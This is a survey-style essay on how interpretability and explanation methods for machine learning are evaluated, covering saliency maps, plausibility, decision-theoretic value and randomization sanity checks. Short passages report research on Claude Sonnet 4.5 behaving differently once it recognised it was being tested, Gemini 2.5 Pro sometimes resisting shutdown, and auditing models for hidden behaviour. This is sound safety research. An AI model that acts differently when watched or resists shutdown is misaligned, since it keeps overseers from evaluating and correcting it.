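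A translation model could have training data in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. If one of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine Spanish word for a doctor, the neuron might represent doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might represent men. Both readings fit all the training data, so top-activating examples from those data cannot distinguish them. A sentence about a female doctor could, because the two readings predict different activations for it.

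Lee and colleagues used their own judgment, not measurements, to rate four families of methods on their three criteria. No family met all three. Attention heatmaps failed every criterion, and SAEs failed on reproducibility. Probes passed on reproducibility but were rated "maybe" on the other two.

Researchers have already met a demanding version of this standard for some narrow claims. He and colleagues preregistered 223 claims about seven language models, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to establish each. They established 220, and 89% took a number of interventions within that range. For example, in one pair of models that recalled facts with perfect accuracy, they showed that the smallest sufficient circuit had two attention heads in one model and three in the other.

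## The case for judging explanations by their use

Some researchers think an explanation is good only if someone can use it to do something better, such as diagnose a patient or repair a faulty model. He and colleagues could establish that a circuit has two attention heads in one model and three in another, but that knowledge does not by itself help anyone do anything.

Doshi-Velez and Kim based an early version of this view on the idea that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want. A bank that wants a fair loan model, for instance, may be unable to write down everything fairness requires, and an explanation could expose a problem that the formal goal left out. Aircraft collision avoidance systems, by contrast, do not need explanations, because engineers understand the problem well and have validated the systems in practice.

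### Evaluation with and without people

The most direct test is to have real users do their real work, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without an explanation, or students might take a test after using a system that gives homework hints. An important baseline is how much a person's explanation helps someone else do the same task. These experiments are slow and expensive, but success in them is strong evidence that an explanation is useful.

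Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so researchers can recruit ordinary people instead of specialists. One such task is forward simulation. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a task that asks people which of two explanations is better. This measures plausibility, so a method could do well just by producing more attractive maps.

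Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. Researchers choose a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for an explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once such experiments have validated the proxy, though it can also suit immature methods and cases where human experiments would be unethical.

They wanted the three levels to inform one another. They imagined a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells, which might show which tasks need similar explanations. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator checking a social media post both have to judge one case quickly, whereas a scientist studying a large biological dataset may have days. The table would be expensive to fill in because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

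For a time, SAE research relied on proxies that nobody had connected to a task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. They now think this slowed them down, because they could not tell from a given error what SAEs could do. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was largely false, but SAEs did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Because of these findings, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

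### From looking to using

In 2023, Stephen Casper argued that weak evaluation hinders progress toward practical tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) takes up this point. On this view, interpretability is engineering, so an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful.

Suppose a researcher makes a feature visualization of a neuron, and it looks like a dog. So far, "this is a dog neuron" is only a hypothesis. She then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds to dogs. This is a weak test, because the neuron could be doing something more complicated that happens to coincide with dogs in those photographs. Finally, she removes the neuron, and the network can no longer recognize dogs but still recognizes everything else. She has now used her interpretation to make a specific change to the network.

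Researchers who accept a visualization without testing it treat a hypothesis as a conclusion. If a whole field does this, it will also tend to favor methods that reveal simple mechanisms, since people can recognize those at a glance. Cherry-picking also rewards methods for their best results, but people who rely on a tool need to know how it performs on average or at its worst. Metrics do not automatically solve these problems, because if each paper invents its own, researchers can choose one that makes their method look good.

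Leavitt and Morcos would also want the researcher to remove the neuron, because this tests a claim about cause and effect. The engineering standard further requires checking whether another tool would have done the job better. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve," meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with prompting and with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, these techniques often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

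Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which an interpretability method did help. In 2025, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simpler technique.

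Nanda and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased toward "exciting" and "fancy" methods. When they investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified the prompt, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

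Success at a task can also mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now." It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. They recommend checking regularly whether success at the task still indicates progress toward the real goal.

### Measuring the value of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to make this standard precise. It defines a task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, and the payoff for each combination. An explanation's value is the amount it adds to the person's expected payoff.

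In their main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none, and a constant between 0 and 1 if the doctor does not perform one. The following numbers are invented, except that Guo and colleagues also set the constant to 0.5 in their own demonstration. A clinic has 100 patients, 40 of whom have the disease. Fifty patients have suspicious scans, and 35 of them are ill. The other 50 have clear scans, and 5 of them are ill. The average payoff is:

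(cases found + 0.5 × patients not biopsied) / 100

| Decision-maker | Biopsies | Cases found | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without scans | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors with scans and the model's predictions | 40 | 22 | 0.52 |
| The same doctors with a heatmap as well | 40 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Ideal reasoner with scans | 50 | 35 | 0.60 |

An ideal reasoner without scans biopsies nobody, because biopsying everyone would lower the average to 0.40. With scans, it biopsies the 50 suspicious cases. Guo and colleagues call the difference of 0.10 in the average the theoretic value of explanation. If this value is close to zero, researchers have little reason to expect any explanation to help with the task.

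In this example, without the heatmap, the doctors biopsy 30 patients with suspicious scans and 10 with clear ones. With it, they biopsy 40 with suspicious scans and none with clear ones. The heatmap's behavioral value, its measured effect on people's decisions, is therefore 0.06. It could have added at most 0.08, the gap between the doctors' original payoff and the ideal one. Here, that gap is also the human-complementary value, the value of the information that the doctors' decisions had not already captured.

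Guo and colleagues prove that any explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction, such as a heatmap, would not help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information about the patient. Such an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the input and the prediction.

The result depends on the payoffs. If avoiding a biopsy were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best policy would be to biopsy nobody, since only 70% of patients with suspicious scans are ill. The scans would then have no value for this decision, and the heatmap could at best lead doctors to order fewer biopsies. When people disagree about payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest value over a range of payoffs.

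They also applied the method to real chest X-ray records. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without any information about individual patients. They inferred the doctors' decisions from radiology reports and tested four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. None contained much information beyond those decisions.

### Plausibility as a goal

Many researchers instead reward plausible explanations, meaning ones that agree with human expectations. For images, they often measure how much a heatmap overlaps with the region a person marked as important. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* lists the usual reasons for this. Plausible explanations are supposed to be easier to understand and trust, and people judge one another's explanations the same way. Agreement might also indicate that the model has learned the features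 an expert would use, or that its prediction is correct.

The paper accepts one part of this case, that training a model to use the same features as people can make the model better. But a researcher who takes a finished model and chooses the heatmap method that overlaps most with those features is optimizing for how convincing the maps are. The model makes the same mistakes as before, and more of them now come with a convincing map.

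An explanation can also be easy to understand without matching expectations. The paper gives the example of a classifier that identifies a bee by the flower in the picture. A heatmap over the flower might puzzle a viewer, but a caption that names the flower would make clear what the classifier relied on. This explanation would get a low overlap score even though it reveals a flaw in the model.

The paper also proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is correct, a person working with the model cannot do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. If the person accepts half of the model's predictions, regardless of whether they are right, and uses their own judgment for the rest, the team's accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75%. Accepting more predictions raises this to at most 80%.

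If explanations instead led the person to accept 90% of correct predictions and only 40% of wrong ones, and the person was still right on 70% of the rejected cases, the team's accuracy would be 86%. The theorem assumes that plausibility determines how likely people are to accept a prediction. Its limit might not apply to a doctor who knows something about the patient that the model does not.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that critics dismiss as rationalizations. Post-hoc explanations, which include saliency maps, come from a separate method that approximates a finished model's reasoning. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary.

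Hatherley and colleagues agree that these explanations are approximations but think they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and doctors trust colleagues whose explanations do not retrace how they reached a judgment. An approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. It can also help justify a decision when the doctor combines it with other evidence, such as the system's reliability and how its developers built it. To reduce over-trust, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors make their own judgment before they see the model's.

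They also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions. This result supports the use of post-hoc explanations, but not plausibility as a goal. The experts improved because they followed more of the model's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. By the theorem, they could not have done both if plausibility were unrelated to correctness. Predicting a model's response to a new input also requires an explanation that is at least roughly faithful, so this part of the defense does not cover explanations unconnected to the model.

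### Helpful but unfaithful, faithful but unhelpful

Someone who cares only about better decisions might keep an explanation that does not depend on the model, though advocates of controls would reject it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting gives no information about a model, though it may have made people read more carefully. Without the random heatmaps, researchers could have credited the whole improvement to the information LIME gave about the model.

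This result complicates Orgad and colleagues' claim that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects genuine model behavior. The claim is convincing when researchers use the finding to change the model. If removing one neuron disables only dog recognition, the network must have depended on that neuron to recognize dogs. The claim is weaker when a person uses the finding to make a decision, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's text classifier example. An auditor who needs to know whether a loan model uses race could not accept such an explanation, however much it helped other users.

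An explanation can be faithful but useless, as a complete record of a network's activations would be. Orgad and colleagues point out that a developer trying to fix a failure needs something more specific than "layers 7 and 9 interact together."

Even readable evidence may not help an auditor. Guo and colleagues had a language model act as an auditor and judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Three SAE features contained nearly all the information relevant to this decision, yet seeing them raised the simulated auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) likewise found that tools that surfaced accurate evidence of a model's hidden behavior often failed to help the AI agent investigating that model.

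Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that even with a perfect measure of faithfulness, people may still interpret a saliency map by eye, so researchers would also have to show that the conclusions people draw from it help with their task.

Judging research by its use could lead the field to abandon valuable work too early. Hooke's observation of cells would have failed such a test in the seventeenth century. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all work has to be useful immediately.

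Nanda and colleagues recommend exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings help. They concede that this approach might miss some breakthroughs, but they expect the field to do more than enough curiosity-driven research anyway because so many researchers enjoy it. Lindsey's team, which they consider unusually successful at exploration, finds such tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

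## Did visual appeal decide which methods spread?

Critics of inspection often say that researchers in the 2010s adopted the methods that produced the most attractive pictures and tested them later, if at all. This causal claim implies that a method with the same mathematics and code but uglier output would have had fewer users.

The papers that introduced these methods are good evidence of what their authors considered proof of quality, but weaker evidence of why other people adopted the methods. Those adopters may have cared more about free code or a short running time. Appearance clearly shaped how researchers developed and presented several methods, but it is much less certain whether it also decided which ones spread.

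### From deconvolution to SmoothGrad

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced the activation of a single unit back to the pixels that caused it. Their method, deconvolution, sets all the other activations in the layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. In networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, the method also records where each maximum was and puts the value back there.

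"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" supported its many pictures with experiments. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across three photographs and found that a unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region the visualization had shown. They also used their pictures to improve the leading image classifier of 2012. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and its second layer showed artifacts caused by moving the filters four pixels at a time. Smaller filters and a step of two pixels cut the network's top-five error from 18.2% to 16.5%.

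This is the kind of practical success that Orgad and colleagues would later ask for. It gave readers of Zeiler and Fergus a reason to use deconvolution besides its visual appeal. It does not prove that deconvolution was necessary, because anyone can view first-layer filters directly as small images.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) was mainly about building networks without max-pooling. Deconvolution failed to produce recognizable images from the higher layers of such a network, so Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals as it moves back through the network. They described the results as "sharper" and "cleaner" than earlier ones, and also as more accurate, but measured none of these qualities. They made the comparison fairer by including a network trained with max-pooling,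 and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) later showed that deconvolution and guided backpropagation can both produce readable pictures from a network with random weights.

Smilkov and colleagues were open about judging SmoothGrad by eye, and they tuned it the same way. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range because it seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the photograph. They averaged 50 noisy copies because more copies made little visible difference. For photographs of everyday objects, they dropped the signs of the gradients because this "produced clearer pictures."

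They also had an argument that did not depend on how the maps looked. In one example, the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply between versions of a photograph that looked identical to a person, so a local average might describe the network better than any single value. They called this a conjecture and acknowledged that the maps might have become sharper for other reasons.

### Grad-CAM's measurements

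Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM located objects and how closely it agreed with another measure of importance, and they tested it with people. Chaszczewicz is therefore wrong to include Grad-CAM in the claim that none of the well-known gradient methods of this period was evaluated quantitatively.

For the location test, the researchers drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the labeled object. When only the network's first guess counted, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradient maps from the same network. In a second test, a method scored a hit if the brightest point of its map fell on the named object, or if it correctly indicated that the object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, compared with 60.3% for a rival method, c-MWP.

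Both tests reward a map for covering the labeled object, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much each mask changed the class score, and compared the results with the maps. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means identical rankings. Grad-CAM's maps matched the masking results better than its competitors' maps did, but the match was still weak.

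The first human study used photographs that contained exactly two labeled categories, such as a horse and a person. The researchers applied each of four techniques to 90 image-category pairs, producing 360 maps. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two categories each map depicted, and collected nine answers per image.

| Technique | Correct answers |
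|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

When people had to tell which of two categories a guided backpropagation map was for, they did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Selvaraju and colleagues still called the method "more aesthetically pleasing" than deconvolution. They then combined it with Grad-CAM to make Guided Grad-CAM, choosing it over deconvolution because its pictures were generally less noisy and deconvolution's had artifacts.

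This is the clearest case in these papers of researchers choosing the better-looking method although it had done worse on a test. The choice was still defensible. The two techniques scored the same once combined with Grad-CAM, so the researchers chose between them by appearance.

The second study tested whether maps could help people recognize the more accurate of two networks. For images that both networks had classified correctly, the researchers showed 54 workers a map from each network. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favored the more accurate network. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

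Both maps thus led people to favor the better network. But the workers may have preferred whichever network had the tidier maps, which would mislead them when a poor network had tidy maps. Neither study included the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, a soft patch of color, on its own.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to examine a classifier that was trained to distinguish doctors from nurses but did worse on a new test set. The maps indicated that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team balanced the images, accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The maps gave the researchers a reason to check for the imbalance, though they could also have found it by counting the men and women in the training set.

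### Synthetic images and the fight against static

Researchers improved optimized feature visualizations over a longer period, mostly by changing how the images looked. Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea in 2009, with almost no constraints on the image. *Feature Visualization* gives a timeline of ten papers from 2009 to 2016. Eight of them, all from 2015 and 2016, describe attempts to suppress static or make the images more natural.

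Making the images more natural had a purpose beyond appearance, because a more natural image may be a better guide to what a unit does with real photographs. But researchers had no measure of how much to constrain the images, and they could easily stop when the picture looked good.

Some choices in *Feature Visualization* had purely visual reasons. The article optimizes class scores instead of probabilities because the images had "better visual quality," and adds a constraint so that transitions between two neurons' images "look better." It also takes some precautions against misleading readers, disclosing in a caption that the researchers hand-picked certain examples for interpretability and including an appendix with the images for every channel.

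Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, objected that people can recognize something in these images only after the constraints have translated the network's state into familiar terms. If so, an image's readability is weak evidence that the method has captured what the network represents. Offert recommended showing many images for each internal state instead of one representative image.

Researchers made strong claims for feature visualization. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects several, including the statement in *Feature Visualization* that "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." *Feature Visualization* supported this claim with pictures. Researchers later ran controlled tests of whether people could use such images to predict a unit's behavior.

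### How common evaluation by example was

These well-known papers might not be typical. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers on explainable AI from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and examined how the 312 that introduced a new method had evaluated it.

A third of the 312 papers evaluated their methods only with examples. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Only 22% tested the method on people, and fewer than a quarter of those, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

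Over the period, the share of papers relying only on examples fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews had found even less evaluation. Nauta and colleagues report that a review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. The reviews covered different venues, so comparing them may exaggerate the improvement.

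Many of the quantitative evaluations measured plausibility, or agreement with what people already believe. In 73 papers, they covered only one property of the explanations, often plausibility. A paper could therefore replace the judgment that its maps looked right with a number that measured much the same thing.

Stephen Casper made a smaller check of more recent work. He searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing "interpretability" and found four. In his judgment, none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value, and one called its results "obviously better" than the alternatives. Casper avoided cherry-picking by including every match, but four papers are a small sample, and he judged them by his own engineering standard.

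Both findings show that researchers could publish a method at a major conference without strong evidence that it worked, but they do not show that attractive pictures brought a method users. To test that, someone would have to track the 312 methods and see whether those supported only by examples spread as widely as the others.

### How practitioners choose

People who use several methods on the same model often have to decide which one to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In the researchers' own tests on photographs, the pixel rankings of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

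In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations of a neural network's predictions. The network predicted a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts showing how much each feature had supposedly raised or lowered the score. Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends."

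Participants favored KernelSHAP, choosing it in 66.7% of disagreements that involved it. It estimates each feature's contribution by testing the model on many altered versions of the input. They chose the least popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends."

Krishna and colleagues grouped the reasons that participants gave:

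| Reason for choosing an explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, because of its theory or because it is newer | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% |

The second reason is plausibility. For example, one participant thought it unlikely that every feature had pushed the prediction in the same direction, and another expected the number of prior crimes to matter. The other two reasons concern the method's reputation and do not require looking at the charts. Familiarity made up a quarter of the reasons given by participants who chose KernelSHAP.

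The study provides little evidence about the appeal of images, because all the methods produced the same kind of bar chart. But the shared format also let the study show that participants had strong preferences even when no method had prettier output. Familiarity, reputation and agreement with intuition can therefore lead people to prefer a method that has no visual advantage.

The participants' accounts of their daily work support the same conclusion. Fourteen said they encountered disagreements in that work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favorite algorithm or one that was easy to implement, and about a third had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two mentioned a measure such as fidelity to the model. One participant favored LIME and SHAP because their packages on GitHub were well documented.

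Many users may also lack the knowledge to choose a method on technical grounds. A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, found that data scientists did not understand leading interpretability techniques well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

There is experimental evidence that presentation affects how people judge explanations of image models. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. The researchers drew the maps as continuous heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that separated important regions from unimportant ones. The drawing style significantly affected people's answers, although it does not change what the model computed.

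Zhao and colleagues also found that people accepted maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little. This may have helped Grad-CAM, because its patches are often larger and smoother than HiResCAM's and could seem better to people judging overlap with an object. But Zhao and colleagues asked whether a map matched an object, not which method people would use, so the effect on adoption is a guess.

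### Appeal and convenience

An attractive method may spread for reasons unrelated to its looks. Chaszczewicz attributes the quick rise of saliency maps partly to how easy they are to code. Guided backpropagation produced cleaner pictures than deconvolution, and it also worked on networks without max-pooling, where deconvolution failed. Researchers may have switched to it for either reason.

Feature visualization had a similar mix of advantages. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* presented the work as building on DeepDream, whose strange images were already popular. A few months later, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid, a free software library for making such images, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The release made the images more visible. It also made them much easier to produce, because readers could reproduce the published pictures in a web browser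 by clicking a button, with "no setup required."

Comparing closely related methods can separate some of these causes. Grad-CAM generalizes an older method called CAM. On networks that CAM can handle, the two produce the same kind of map by essentially the same calculation, so appearance cannot explain a preference for Grad-CAM on those networks. Convenience can explain a preference for Grad-CAM, because using CAM on other networks meant rebuilding and retraining them, which raised the classification error by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, and came with public code and an online demonstration.

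SmoothGrad is the opposite case. The plain gradient map was four years older, simpler to code, and took about a fiftieth of the compute that SmoothGrad needs at its recommended setting. Convenience and an early start can't explain why someone would switch to SmoothGrad, so its cleaner output is the obvious candidate explanation.

Some later users gave this reason. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) introduces SmoothGrad as an improvement on older maps whose noise makes them difficult to interpret. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes SmoothGrad's maps as "more aligned with human expectations" but slightly less precise about the model's behavior at the exact input. These are only two examples, and a user might also believe that averaging removes error. Even so, the case for visual appeal is fairly strong in this comparison.

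Comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM is less informative. HiResCAM takes about as much compute and, for some networks, is provably more faithful. If researchers still prefer Grad-CAM, its smoother patches may be the reason, but Grad-CAM also came out four years earlier, so users already had code and published examples for it when HiResCAM appeared.

Theoretical guarantees can attract users too. In Krishna and colleagues' study, 86% of the reasons participants gave for choosing Integrated Gradients were that its paper was better, and one participant called the method more rigorous because of its axioms. This is evidence that users don't respond only to output, although they may cite theory because it sounds more respectable than taste.

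The figures available here on actual use are crude. Krishna and colleagues asked 19 participants about their own work, and 14 used LIME, 14 used SHAP and 13 used some gradient method. Chaszczewicz cites a 2022 review to show that explanations are still being considered in healthcare despite their known limitations, but gives no counts for particular methods. If the most attractive methods were also the easiest to use, even exact counts could not show whether visual appeal or ease of use made them spread.

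An experiment could separate the effect of visual appeal from that of ease of use. Suppose researchers randomly assigned 400 practitioners to four versions of a new method, 100 to each. All versions would compute the same numbers, but two would display them as a soft, colorful heatmap and two as a plain gray grid. Within each pair, one version would run with one line of code and the other would require retraining the model. The following table gives invented shares of people still using the method after six months.

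| | Requires retraining | One line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 10% | 30% |
| Colorful heatmap | 15% | 35% |

Here convenience adds 20 percentage points and appearance adds 5. If only the plain, inconvenient version and the colorful, convenient one had existed, an observer would see a 25-point difference and could not tell how much of it was due to each factor.

Historical records could give a rougher answer. Researchers could count how many papers used each method every month, note when popular software libraries added it, and have people rate its pictures without knowing which method made them. A jump in use soon after a library added an old method would suggest that convenience drove its spread. Appeal would be the better explanation if highly rated methods spread faster than others of similar age, computing requirements and library support. The records could also show whether,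 after 2018, people stopped using the methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests or kept using them because they liked the pictures.

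## Can an image look right and say little about the model?

Randomization tests have shown that an image can look right and reveal little about the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and found that two popular methods still produced almost the same saliency maps. Later studies explained why this happens and found weaknesses in the tests, which limit what passing or failing them proves about a method.

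### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test destroys what a network has learned, layer by layer. A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change as this happens. Adebayo and colleagues began with the top layer, which computes the class scores. They reset its weights to small random numbers, made a new map, reset the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variation, they reset one layer and kept the others intact.

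The second test changes the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorization, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a method gave the same map of a CT scan for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

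The researchers compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which compare the pixels' order of importance, one keeping the signs of the values and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. When the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four measures averaged very close to zero, which suggested that a high score meant real similarity.

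Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. For one network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps of handwritten digits, but the maps still marked most of the digit and could have been mistaken for explanations.

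### Edges without a trained model

Adebayo and colleagues compared interpretability methods with an edge detector, which uses no model. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's. When the researchers removed everything except the edges from a photograph, these methods produced much the same map as they did for the full photograph.

A very small network shows how edges can appear in a map without any training. It slides one random three-by-three filter over a gray image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. Inside a uniform region, such as a clear sky, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Where the sky meets a roof, the active positions change, and so does the gradient. The map therefore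 shows an outline of the roof, although the filter was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

### Why the bird stays visible

The results for two other methods, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images running from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

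In maps of a junco, the bird remained recognizable after the researchers randomized many layers. SSIM, the edge measure and the unsigned rank correlation also remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The multiplication explains the difference. Suppose an image has four pixels, of which two are black:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
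|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.8 |

The black pixels get zero whatever the gradient is, so the image alone determines where the map can be bright. In absolute values, the two maps are (0, 0, 3.0, 2.0) and (0, 0, 2.5, 2.8), and both show the same shape. Their rank correlation is 0.78. With the signs restored, it is −0.33, because the third pixel counts against the class in the second map. Over thousands of pixels, random signs agree about as often as they disagree, so the signed correlation is near zero.

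In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations, both visually and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018), where they blamed the comparison more than integrated gradients, a method they had helped to develop. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to all those pixels for any network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between explanations. Even two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if zeros replace the numbers in the same half of the positions in both lists.

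When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation after randomization dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two different lists of random numbers gives a correlation of about 0.42, so most of what remained came from the image itself. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They also drew positive and negative values separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed sign as they randomized the network.

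The two groups therefore agree that the signed values change, and their conclusions are compatible. Sundararajan and Taly conclude that integrated gradients is sensitive to the weights, while Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone looking at an ordinary heatmap would not notice the change. Sundararajan and Taly also say they have not shown that such methods are trustworthy, and they agree that people use the pictures and not the numbers.

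In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. Without it, integrated gradients maps from an Inception classifier looked random by the third randomized layer, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

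### Averaging, clipping and scaling

SmoothGrad changes a map in a different way, by averaging. If M(x) is the gradient map of an image x, SmoothGrad computes:

(1/n) × [M(x + g₁) + M(x + g₂) + … + M(x + gₙ)]

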